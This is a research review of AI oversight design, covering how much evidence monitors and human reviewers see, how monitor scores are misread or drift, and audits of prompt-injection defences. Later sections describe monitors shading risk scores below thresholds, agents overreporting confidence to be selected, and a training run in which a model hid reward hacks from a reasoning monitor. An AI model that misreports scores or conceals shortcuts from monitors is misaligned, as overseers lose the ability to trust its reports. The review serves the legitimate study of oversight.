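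To find out why, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with repeated copies of the harmful passage. The share caught then fell only from 85% to 68%, which suggests that dilution reduces detection more than length does. In another test on six of the classifiers, cutting the text down to the harmful passage raised the share caught from 47.8% to 70.2%, while keeping an equal amount of random text instead lowered it to 24.0%. Shortening a record therefore helps only if whoever shortens it can find the harmful passage and keep it.

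Small amounts of irrelevant text can matter too, but studies disagree about how much:

- She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added harmless documents to harmful requests. This changed about 11% of five classifiers' verdicts, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. One document did most of the damage.
- *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) added irrelevant details, such as version numbers, to the safety policy that four models were applying. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe.
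- Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found no notable loss of accuracy when they gave 13 models irrelevant explanations. Relevant explanations of new slang and recent events improved the models' judgements.

The explanations that Alloula and colleagues used were short, which may be why they did no harm. One of the other two studies found missed harm and the other found false alarms, so a designer can't correct for irrelevant text just by raising or lowering the threshold.

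Agent sessions contain both relevant and irrelevant steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judging individual steps were 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate on long sessions, and their accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), models choosing the better of two sessions were fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but several did worse than chance above 32,000. Long sessions usually involve harder tasks too, so length may not explain the whole decline.

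*StepShield* (2026) avoids this problem by varying how much of the same sessions a model was given. The model caught 58% of rogue behaviour when given only the current step, 62% when also given the five steps before it, and 60% when given the full history up to that step. These differences are small, and the model still did better with the full history than with the current step alone. But the sessions had at most 20 steps, whereas a working agent can take hundreds.

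The newest models find facts in long records much more reliably. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on inputs of 512,000 tokens, and they scored close to the maximum on recall tests. The same models often did no better than simple guessing strategies when they had to follow a long series of changes, such as coins moving between piles, without writing code. A reviewer built on such a model would probably find the message where the user gave permission to delete a folder, but it might lose track of whether that permission still applied after the user had narrowed it, withdrawn it and partly restored it.

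Finding unaltered evidence isn't always enough for a model to use it well. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), longer inputs reduced the performance of five older models by 13.9% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve everything relevant. Telling a model to write out the relevant evidence before solving the problem helped. This resembles a monitor choosing excerpts, except that the same model then uses them.

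Passing on only a score doesn't solve the problem of long records, because the monitor still has to read them. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that can output only a decision. Its accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000.

### The same reviewer with different evidence

Comparisons between products change the model, the cases and the evidence all at once. Two recent experiments kept the model and the cases fixed.

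Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into sessions from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a model that read only the user's request and the final reply could not tell these sessions from the corresponding clean ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty sessions, depending on the fault, and flagged the clean ones just as often. Without the clean sessions for comparison, those rates would have looked like partial success. When the same model checked every step, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 clean sessions.

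*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice closer to the one Anthropic and OpenAI face. It describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace. Software records what the command did and produces a short report of the effects that matter, such as changed files or attempts to use the network. A language model reads the report and approves or blocks the command. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace.

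Wu and colleagues made 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would destroy a file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. They then varied what one reviewing model could read.

| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
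| Command and report of effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue, command and report of effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, more dialogue made the reviewer more suspicious of every task, so it prevented more harm but also blocked more harmless work. The report reduced both errors because it contained the only information that distinguished a dangerous task from its harmless twin. Replacing the report with a model's prediction of the effects brought harm down to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

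The reviewer seems to have done worse when it saw the dialogue as well as the report, with harm in 8 tasks instead of 1. That fits Anthropic's finding that a fuller transcript can hurt performance, but Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so the experiment needs repeating. The report is also very selective, with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes in a broader set of tests, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw log of system activity.

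These results favour selecting evidence by a fixed rule, at least for this kind of danger. Every dangerous task deleted or overwrote a file, which is what the report records. On the broader set, which also included leaked information and weakened security, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% for five systems that judged from text alone. One of the five was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Neither set included an attacker who knew about the report and tried to plant text in it.

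An experiment that settled the question would extend this design to the evidence that Chrome, Claude Code and Codex treat differently. Researchers would take one reviewing model and one set of cases, and change only what the model reads:

- the proposed action alone
- the action and the user's messages
- both of these plus the agent's text
- both plus the tool outputs
- both plus facts that software has looked up
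- the entire record
- another monitor's score and flags, alone and with each of the inputs above.

Adding the agent's text and the tool outputs separately would show which of them made Anthropic's classifier less reliable. The test cases should include honest mistakes, overeager actions and prompt injections, since evidence that improves reviews of one may worsen reviews of another. Researchers should pair every dangerous case with a closely matched harmless one, so that a reviewer can't score well by blocking everything. They should also run each case with and without a long, irrelevant session history, and let attackers adapt separately to each version of the reviewer.

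The experiment would need far more than 52 dangerous cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 17% to 12%, researchers would need about 770 dangerous cases for each version of the reviewer. If every version judged the same cases, and two versions disagreed on one case in ten, about 310 would be enough.

If seeing tool outputs helped a reviewer catch more honest mistakes but made it miss more prompt injections, developers could use two reviewers. One would read the outputs and could only block an action, while the other would never see them and would also have to approve the action. If reviewers given only facts looked up by software did as well on every kind of case as those given the entire record, there would be little reason to show them the rest.

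## Do people decide better with the evidence, the score or both?

People who see both the evidence and a score should decide at least as well as people who see only one, provided they combine the two correctly. In experiments, people often combine them badly. The most detailed experiments come from radiology, fact-checking and simulated control rooms, so their results apply only partly to people who review AI agents.

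### Radiologists with predictions, histories or both

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI model's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. For each disease, they gave a probability and said whether to treat or follow up. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so accuracy meant agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

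In AI oversight terms, the X-ray and the history are raw evidence. The prediction is a risk score from a monitor that was given the X-ray but not the history.

The history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdicts by 4%. The predictions did not significantly reduce it, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions. Their probabilities moved 18% closer to the model's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. But the predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

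Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. They fitted the radiologists' answers to a formula for the odds of disease:

log(odds after seeing the prediction) = b × log(F) + d × log(odds before seeing it)

Here F is the factor by which the prediction should change the odds. A reader who combines everything correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the model far too little weight. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

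Underweighting a useful prediction reduces its benefit but can't make it harmful. The harm came from the radiologists' second error, which was to treat the prediction as independent of their own reading even though both were based on the same X-ray.

This error can lead a radiologist to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose they see what looks like a clear sign of a disease that 20% of patients have, and the model gives a probability of 40%. Taken alone, 40% suggests the disease is more likely. But the model would usually give a much higher figure if the sign were real, so 40% is a reason to doubt the sign. In 22.5% of assessments, the prediction taken alone pointed in the opposite direction from the correct adjustment, and seeing it made the radiologists less accurate in those cases.

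Someone reviewing an agent could make the same mistake. If they find what looks like a planted instruction in an email, a score of 0.3 from a monitor that read the same email should probably make them less worried, even if most actions score 0.01.

A displayed prediction can also distract people from other evidence. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which radiologists had varying access to predictions and clinical histories. Without predictions, the history helped most in the cases where it mattered most, but when predictions were shown, the radiologists moved furthest from the right answer in those same cases. Some reduction in the use of the history is rational, because a good prediction leaves less for it to add, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times the rational amount. The radiologists worked as hard as before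 but put less of their effort into the history.

Agarwal and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind on average, so the problem may be concentrated in cases where the history matters a lot. In AI oversight, those would be decisions that depend on something the monitor never read, such as a phone call in which the customer approved the payment.

### Counting the same fact twice

Correlation neglect means treating two related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose one in ten payments sent to a reviewer is fraudulent, and emails announcing new bank details are six times as common with fraudulent payments as with honest ones. A reviewer who reads such an email should raise the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

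If the reviewer also sees a high score from a monitor that judged only that email, the probability is still 40%, because the score adds no new evidence. But a reviewer who treats the score as separate evidence would multiply the odds by six again, to 36:9, and arrive at 80%. With a threshold of 50%, they would block a payment that they should allow. If they gave the score only a quarter of the weight that separate evidence would deserve, roughly as the radiologists did, they would arrive at 51%, which is closer to 40% but still over the threshold.

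Double-counting can also let dangerous actions through, as in the earlier example of the authorized deletion.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this error. In their model, the benefit of showing someone an AI's output is the value of the new information in it minus the loss from using it badly. The balance depends on overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

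| Overlap | Effect of showing the AI's output to a person |
|---|---|
| Low | It helps even if the person neglects the correlation |
| Intermediate | A weak AI makes the person worse, while a strong enough one helps |
| High | It is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone |

In the model, if the AI improves but people don't get better at using its output, letting the AI decide alone eventually beats showing its output to a person, whatever the overlap. This result is theoretical, and the model leaves out the underweighting that partly protected the radiologists.

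The model gives a reason to build monitors that use information the reviewer doesn't have. A score based on how a payee has behaved with thousands of other customers overlaps little with the log in front of the reviewer. A score based only on that log overlaps with it a lot, although it may still help a reviewer who has no time to read the log.

### How much of a prediction people use

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much useful information people get from a prediction. They reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, with and without an AI model's predictions.

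They measure how much an ideal decision-maker could improve with a given source of information, compared with having no information about the particular video. They set 100% as the improvement possible with the AI's predictions, people's judgements, and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face, all combined.

| Source of information | Share of the total value |
|---|---|
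| The AI's predictions | about 65% |
| Judgements by people without the AI | about 15% |
| Judgements by people shown the AI's predictions | about 30% |

People's judgements were roughly twice as valuable when they saw the AI's predictions, but still less than half as valuable as the predictions alone. The percentages used to measure this value are not accuracy rates, and the AI's accuracy of about 65% on unseen videos matches one of them only by coincidence.

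Guo and colleagues then tested whether a better explanation could help. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One version of the model used two features that people couldn't interpret, so its predictions contained information they lacked. With this model, seeing only the prediction reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a standard explanation, which listed how much each feature had changed the predicted price, left the reduction almost unchanged at 5.88 points. When the list also highlighted the features that added most to people's own knowledge, the reduction was 6.94 points.

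The gain is modest, and Guo and colleagues designed the task so that the model would have something to add. But the result suggests that a monitor's report should start with what the reviewer is least likely to know. For the electrician's invoice, the report would start with the white text that the bookkeeper can't see rather than the amount already on the screen.

### Leaving confident cases to software

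If people use scores badly, the case is stronger for selective automation, in which the AI decides cases above one threshold or below another and people review only those in between. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, earned more for accurate answers, and could always search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

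In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%, but the people and the AI were right about different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

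People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. But they didn't rely on the AI's rating enough to make up for the reduced effort. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this underreaction almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own research, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

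In the second stage, 2,000 new participants worked under five policies:

| Who decides | What people learn from the AI | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | Its probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Software decides the confident cases | Nothing | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
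| Software decides the confident cases | Its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that software decided. The policy in the last row was the most accurate, as expected from the first stage. But showing the probability in the uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, which could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from choosing which cases people should judge.

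When people had to decide every case, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. In the radiology study, predictions brought no such gain. One possible reason is that the radiologists' information overlapped more with their model's. Both read the same image, while the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. Showing one of three probability levels worked as well as showing the exact figure, so reviewers of AI agents may lose little if they see a score rounded to low, medium or high.

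The radiology study gives even stronger support for dividing up the cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, if missing a disease is a very serious error, radiologists should be involved in about half of the decisions on one common finding, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

Selective automation is harder to apply to AI oversight than to fact-checking, for two reasons. First, a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" counted equally in the fact-checking experiment, but a missed danger usually does far more harm than a wrongful block. With the figures from the earlier example of a five-minute review, software should decide alone only when the probability of danger is below 0.8% or above 92%. Second, nobody in the experiment was trying to make GPT-4o confidently wrong. An attacker who can do this to a monitor also keeps the case from reaching a human reviewer.

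Better AI also reduces what people can add. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Evidence without the verdict

In uncertain cases, the AI may have found useful evidence even if its verdict is unreliable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people do better when they see this evidence without the verdict. The task was to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence.

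The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of several unaided people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people did better, with 71.3% right against the checker's 60.5%. Using people's answers for those 280 sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving those people the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

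When people saw only the search results and quotations, they did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. When they also saw the checker's labels, confidence and explanations, they accepted its mistakes too readily.

Two other experiments fit this pattern. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check an AI's answers against a source document. Compared with showing the document alone, adding a written explanation made people accept more answers. Adding retrieved passages made them accept fewer and tended to make them too sceptical, so showing evidence without a verdict isn't always safe. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and some saw its two most likely answers. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own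 answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so there was no sign that the suggestions misled people.

For a doubtful payment, a monitor could therefore give the bookkeeper the email, the account history and two possible explanations, such as "the supplier has changed banks" and "someone has tampered with the invoice". It could use the score of 0.6 only to decide whether the payment needs review.

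This advantage may not last. As participants in the DeepMind study gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the assistance that had steered them most towards the checker's verdict became harmful. A developer who tests a review screen on new staff may therefore need to test it again once those staff are used to it.

### Approving one command after another

Raw evidence helps only if people read it. Before auto mode, Claude Code's usual safeguard was to show the user a proposed command and ask for permission. Anthropic tested this safeguard with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

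The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published counts, the full comparison is:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Asking for permission after the classifier had approved a command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and each harmless command would have needed another click.

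The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad approval. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about dangerous commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. Someone who approves everything never blocks harmless work, so the 13.6% and the 89% are only half of the comparison.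 In Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic's data on real users suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off to avoid the requests altogether. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and cover more work, so they may seem worth reading, but users may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

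Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

### Alarms that operators can check

An alarm gives the user a particular reason to be suspicious, whereas a permission request does not, because it appears for harmless and dangerous commands alike. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied what people do when many alarms are false, and whether access to the underlying data helps. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers while the participants also did mental arithmetic. Depending on the group,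 between 10% and 90% of alarms were real, and the participants knew roughly how reliable the alarms were.

In the first experiment, participants couldn't check the alarms. When only 10% of alarms were real, participants ended up acting on about 16% of all alarms. Of the 35 people in groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms they saw. Ignoring alarms this often is a sensible way to maximize the number of correct decisions. If 10% of alarms are real, ignoring all of them is right 90% of the time, but it misses every real fault.

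In the second experiment, participants could open a display that showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. Having the display almost eliminated the habit of ignoring alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, people checked most of them, and 98% of their responses to alarms were correct. When 70% of alarms were real, people more often acted without checking, so only 82% of their responses were correct.

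In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, checking reduced the amount of arithmetic participants completed by about 19% compared with the first experiment. When Manzey and colleagues lengthened a check to about 14 seconds, people checked only slightly less often. Adding a third task reduced checking more, and people went back to ignoring most alarms where 10% of them were real.

In the earlier agent monitoring example, about one flag in twelve was real, which is close to the 10% condition. A reviewer who receives only those flags has good reason to start ignoring them, and access to the evidence could prevent this. But access would probably help less than it did in the simulated plant, where the display always showed the right answer within seconds. An agent's log may take five minutes to read and still leave the reviewer unsure.

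### What a trial with agent logs would need

For now, reviewers' time seems best spent on a small number of doubtful cases, with evidence that is quick to check and adds something to the monitor's judgement. Nobody in these experiments had to use an AI agent's full record, a score, or both to decide whether the agent was dangerous. The earlier trial design, in which one group sees the score and another sees the score and the record, couldn't show whether people do best with the record alone. Researchers would need a third group that sees only the record to find out whether seeing the score makes people double-count evidence or read less of the record.

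The轴share of dangerous cases in the trial might also affect the results, because Manzey and colleagues found that people check and ignore alarms differently depending on how many are real. Making half of the cases dangerous would require fewer reviews, but the results might not hold at realistic rates. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, each group would need about 100,000 reviews to include 100 dangerous actions. Limiting the trial to flagged actions, of which one in twelve is dangerous, would reduce this to about 1,200.

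The reviewers should also have other tasks to do, and shouldn't learn the right answer after each case. The fact-checkers learned it, but someone who wrongly approves an agent's action may not discover the mistake for months, if ever.

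## Can the decision-maker misread or game a score?

In the experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers, a probability of 0.7 meant the same thing throughout. In a working oversight system, a score's meaning can change as developers replace monitors, adjust thresholds and combine several scores into one. If developers don't tell the decision-maker about these changes, the decision-maker can misread a score even if nobody has tampered with it. A score can also mislead because the monitor, the decision-maker's owner or the monitored agent benefits from changing it.

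### The same threshold with a new monitor

Suppose a bank holds any payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more. The table shows how its old monitor and two replacements would score the same 1,000 unusual payments. The old monitor is calibrated, and both replacements rank the payments in the same order as it does.

| Payments | Fraudulent | Old monitor | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
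| 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 810 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With the old monitor, the rule holds 40 payments, 36 of them fraudulent. With Replacement A it holds 90, 61 of them fraudulent, and with Replacement B it holds none. All three monitors are equally good at telling the groups apart, so the bank could restore the old behaviour by moving the threshold to 0.80 for A or 0.60 for B. But a decision-maker who sees only scores may not know that the threshold needs to move. If the number of holds suddenly doubles, the cause could be a new monitor or a wave of fraud.

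### An audit of 5,000 decisions

Misreading is harder to spot when a system combines several scores. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, a system they had built. It screens text before it reaches a language model that uses tools, and either allows the text, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. They examined its individual decisions on 5,000 test texts, 3,479 of them malicious.

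CASCADE's decision takes several steps:

1. A set of rules looks for suspicious patterns and produces a risk score, a category and the type of injection.
2. A second component compares the text with 565 reference texts and produces a score between 0 and 1.
3. A policy stage fuses these outputs into one decision score. According to the documentation, it sends the text for review at 0.36 and blocks it at 0.49.
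4. Two further rules can send a text for review whatever its decision score, for example when the first two components disagree.

In an optional version, a language model rereads some of the texts sent for review and can block them. The results depend heavily on whether "sent for review" counts as a detection:

| | Without the language model | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts caught, counting reviews | 94.77% | 94.77% |
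| Harmless texts flagged, counting reviews | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| Malicious texts caught, counting only blocks | 0.80% | 42.28% |
| Harmless texts flagged, counting only blocks | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| All texts sent to a person | 68.5% | 38.6% |

A reader who saw only the first two rows would think the two versions were identical, although the language model changed 1,492 decisions from review to block. Someone comparing CASCADE with a system that reports only blocks could correctly give CASCADE's false positive rate as either 11.70% or 1.51%. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time. Most of the test texts were malicious, but even if nearly all traffic were harmless, the version without the language model would send about 10% of it to reviewers. At five minutes per review, that is about 850 hours for every 100,000 texts.

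### Thresholds that differed from the documentation

Few of CASCADE's blocks came from its documented threshold of 0.49. In the version without the language model, the threshold rule blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the remaining 4,952. A separate component supplied the thresholds for each request and used different ones during a warm-up period, which lasts 50 requests by default. CASCADE blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but sent them to review when the identical texts came up again. A developer who tried the system on 40 examples would have seen the threshold rule block texts and missed that it stopped soon afterwards.

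The other 27 blocks came from a filter designed to inspect tool outputs. Because the test had no tool outputs, CASCADE ran the filter on the first 100 characters of each input. The filter reacted mainly to words such as "password", and it blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. Those 23 texts account for the entire 1.51% false positive rate.

The review threshold was also hard to establish. The released code contained four candidate values, and the deployment files set it to 0.42, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş worked out from the scores that the real value was 0.36. One adjustment moves certain scores to exactly 0.05 below the threshold and another moves them to 0.02 below it, which matches the clusters of 158 scores at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34.

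CASCADE logged the second component's score but not the fused score that determined the outcome. For 1,552 texts, the stated reason for the decision was a score below the review threshold, but 1,030 of them had a logged score of 0.36 or more. Anyone who compared the logged score with the threshold would have thought two-thirds of these decisions were mistakes.

The detection rates are a poor guide to real attacks. About two-thirds of the test texts consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only with malicious texts or only with harmless ones. A rule based only on the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE caught 85.84% of malicious texts and flagged 21.13% of harmless ones. The audit covers only one system, so it shows that these misreadings can happen but not how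 common they are.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A risk score is useful because low scores usually go with safe actions. Someone who benefits from a low score can look for ways to get one without making the action safer.

Ball models one form of gaming, in which senders fake the features behind a score. The monitor and the decision-maker's owner can also have reasons to prefer a particular score or threshold.

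### A monitor that shades its reports

A monitor that believes the risk is 0.71 could report 0.69 to stay below a threshold of 0.70. It would have an incentive to do this if, for example, its developer trained it to avoid interrupting users. A common way to encourage honest probabilities is a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty designed so that the best report is the monitor's true belief. With a squared penalty, a misreport of size d costs d², multiplied by a weight η. If crossing the threshold brings a benefit b, misreporting pays when

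b > η × d²

For a misreport of 0.02 and a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.0004. Almost any benefit from crossing the threshold would be larger.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with agents competing to have their work used. Each agent reported its confidence in its contribution, and the system selected the two with the highest reports. The agents therefore gained by overreporting, whereas a monitor trained to avoid interruptions would gain by underreporting.

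Zhou and colleagues built 50 cases near a cutoff and calculated the best report for an agent that had just missed selection. They then tested language models on 200 web-search queries and told them the payoff rules. In one version, the models also had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report.

| Payoff rule | Constructed cases where crossing the cutoff pays | Models that crossed it, without the tool | Models that crossed it, with the tool |
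|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for selection | 100% | 95.8% | Not tested |
| Same reward, plus a proper scoring rule | 28% | 51.6% | 75.3% |
| Audited payment rule | 0% | Not tested | 0.8% |

The last two columns cover only agents that would not have been selected if they had reported honestly. When the models restated their confidence with nothing to gain, none of these agents crossed the cutoff, so the crossings weren't just random variation. A reward for selection raised the average report by 0.218, far more than an agent just short of a cutoff would need.

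The audited payment rule subtracts whatever the agent gains from being selected, charges the agent for the value others lose when it takes their place, and scores the agent's report against the truth in random audits. A simpler rule without the charge for displacing others brought crossings down to 2.1%. That rule probably suits a single monitor better, since it isn't competing with anyone.

Both rules depend on knowing how much the agent gains from being selected. When Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error into that estimate, the full rule selected the same agents in the same order as it would have with honest reports in only 46.5% of cases, and the simpler rule did so in about 15%. In oversight, a developer may not know what a monitor gains from a low score, because the incentive could be a side effect of training.

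Better calibration doesn't solve this either. The model with the most accurate private beliefs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, misreported them the most under the proper scoring rule. This may only reflect how far its beliefs were from the cutoff, but it shows that a monitor can estimate risks accurately and still misreport them.

### An owner who moves the threshold

The owner of a decision-maker can reduce interruptions by raising the score threshold for flagging an action, without changing the monitor itself. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 1,089 of 100,000 actions, 90 of them dangerous, and missed 10 dangerous ones. Suppose the owner raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, and the monitor now flags 500 actions, 80 of them dangerous. At five minutes per flag, reviewers save about 49 hours. The monitor appears to have improved because the share of flagged actions that are dangerous rises from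 8% to 16%, but it now misses 20 dangerous actions instead of 10.

The team notices the saving immediately but may never learn about the ten extra misses. If the owner repeats the change whenever reviewers complain, the result is threshold drift, in which small changes, each made for a sensible reason, add up to a much weaker check.

Software can cause drift automatically. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) describes a security system that limits how many tool calls an agent makes during a task, how many of those calls change something, and how much text the agent processes. The starting limits come from past runs of similar tasks. When an agent is about to exceed a limit, RATION holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies the limit by 1.5 so it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity.

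A limit of 10 therefore rises to 15, then 22.5, then about 34 after three interventions, and to about 114 after six. The increase is the same whether the alarm was right or wrong. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly, with each restart permitted individually. Under a limit of 10 calls that change something, an agent that ignored every prompt to reconsider could restart the service 33 times with only three interventions.

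This seems to have done little harm in their tests. RATION also enforces hard limits from the user's request, such as a maximum number of emails, and those don't rise. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, adding the adjustable limits reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%. Starting them at the highest level seen in past runs, instead of the level that 95% of runs stayed below, made almost no difference. On another benchmark, attacks designed to beat RATION succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for ordinary attacks, but mostly by tampering with tool descriptions. Du and colleagues don't report an attack aimed at wearing down the limits.

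### An agent that hides its shortcuts

An agent can also learn to avoid whatever the monitor penalizes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, also called reward hacks, pass a task's checks without achieving its purpose. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

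Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The effect was measured in a small run that was not part of any production model, so its size could differ elsewhere.

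An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught far more shortcuts than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Including the monitor's judgement in the training reward improved behaviour at first, but under stronger training pressure the models learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa cite the Gemini result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This policy helps keep the reasoning reliable as evidence, but models may still work out that someone is watching. OpenAI has found that models increasingly reason about how people grade or oversee them, and warns that this reasoning may not remain readable.

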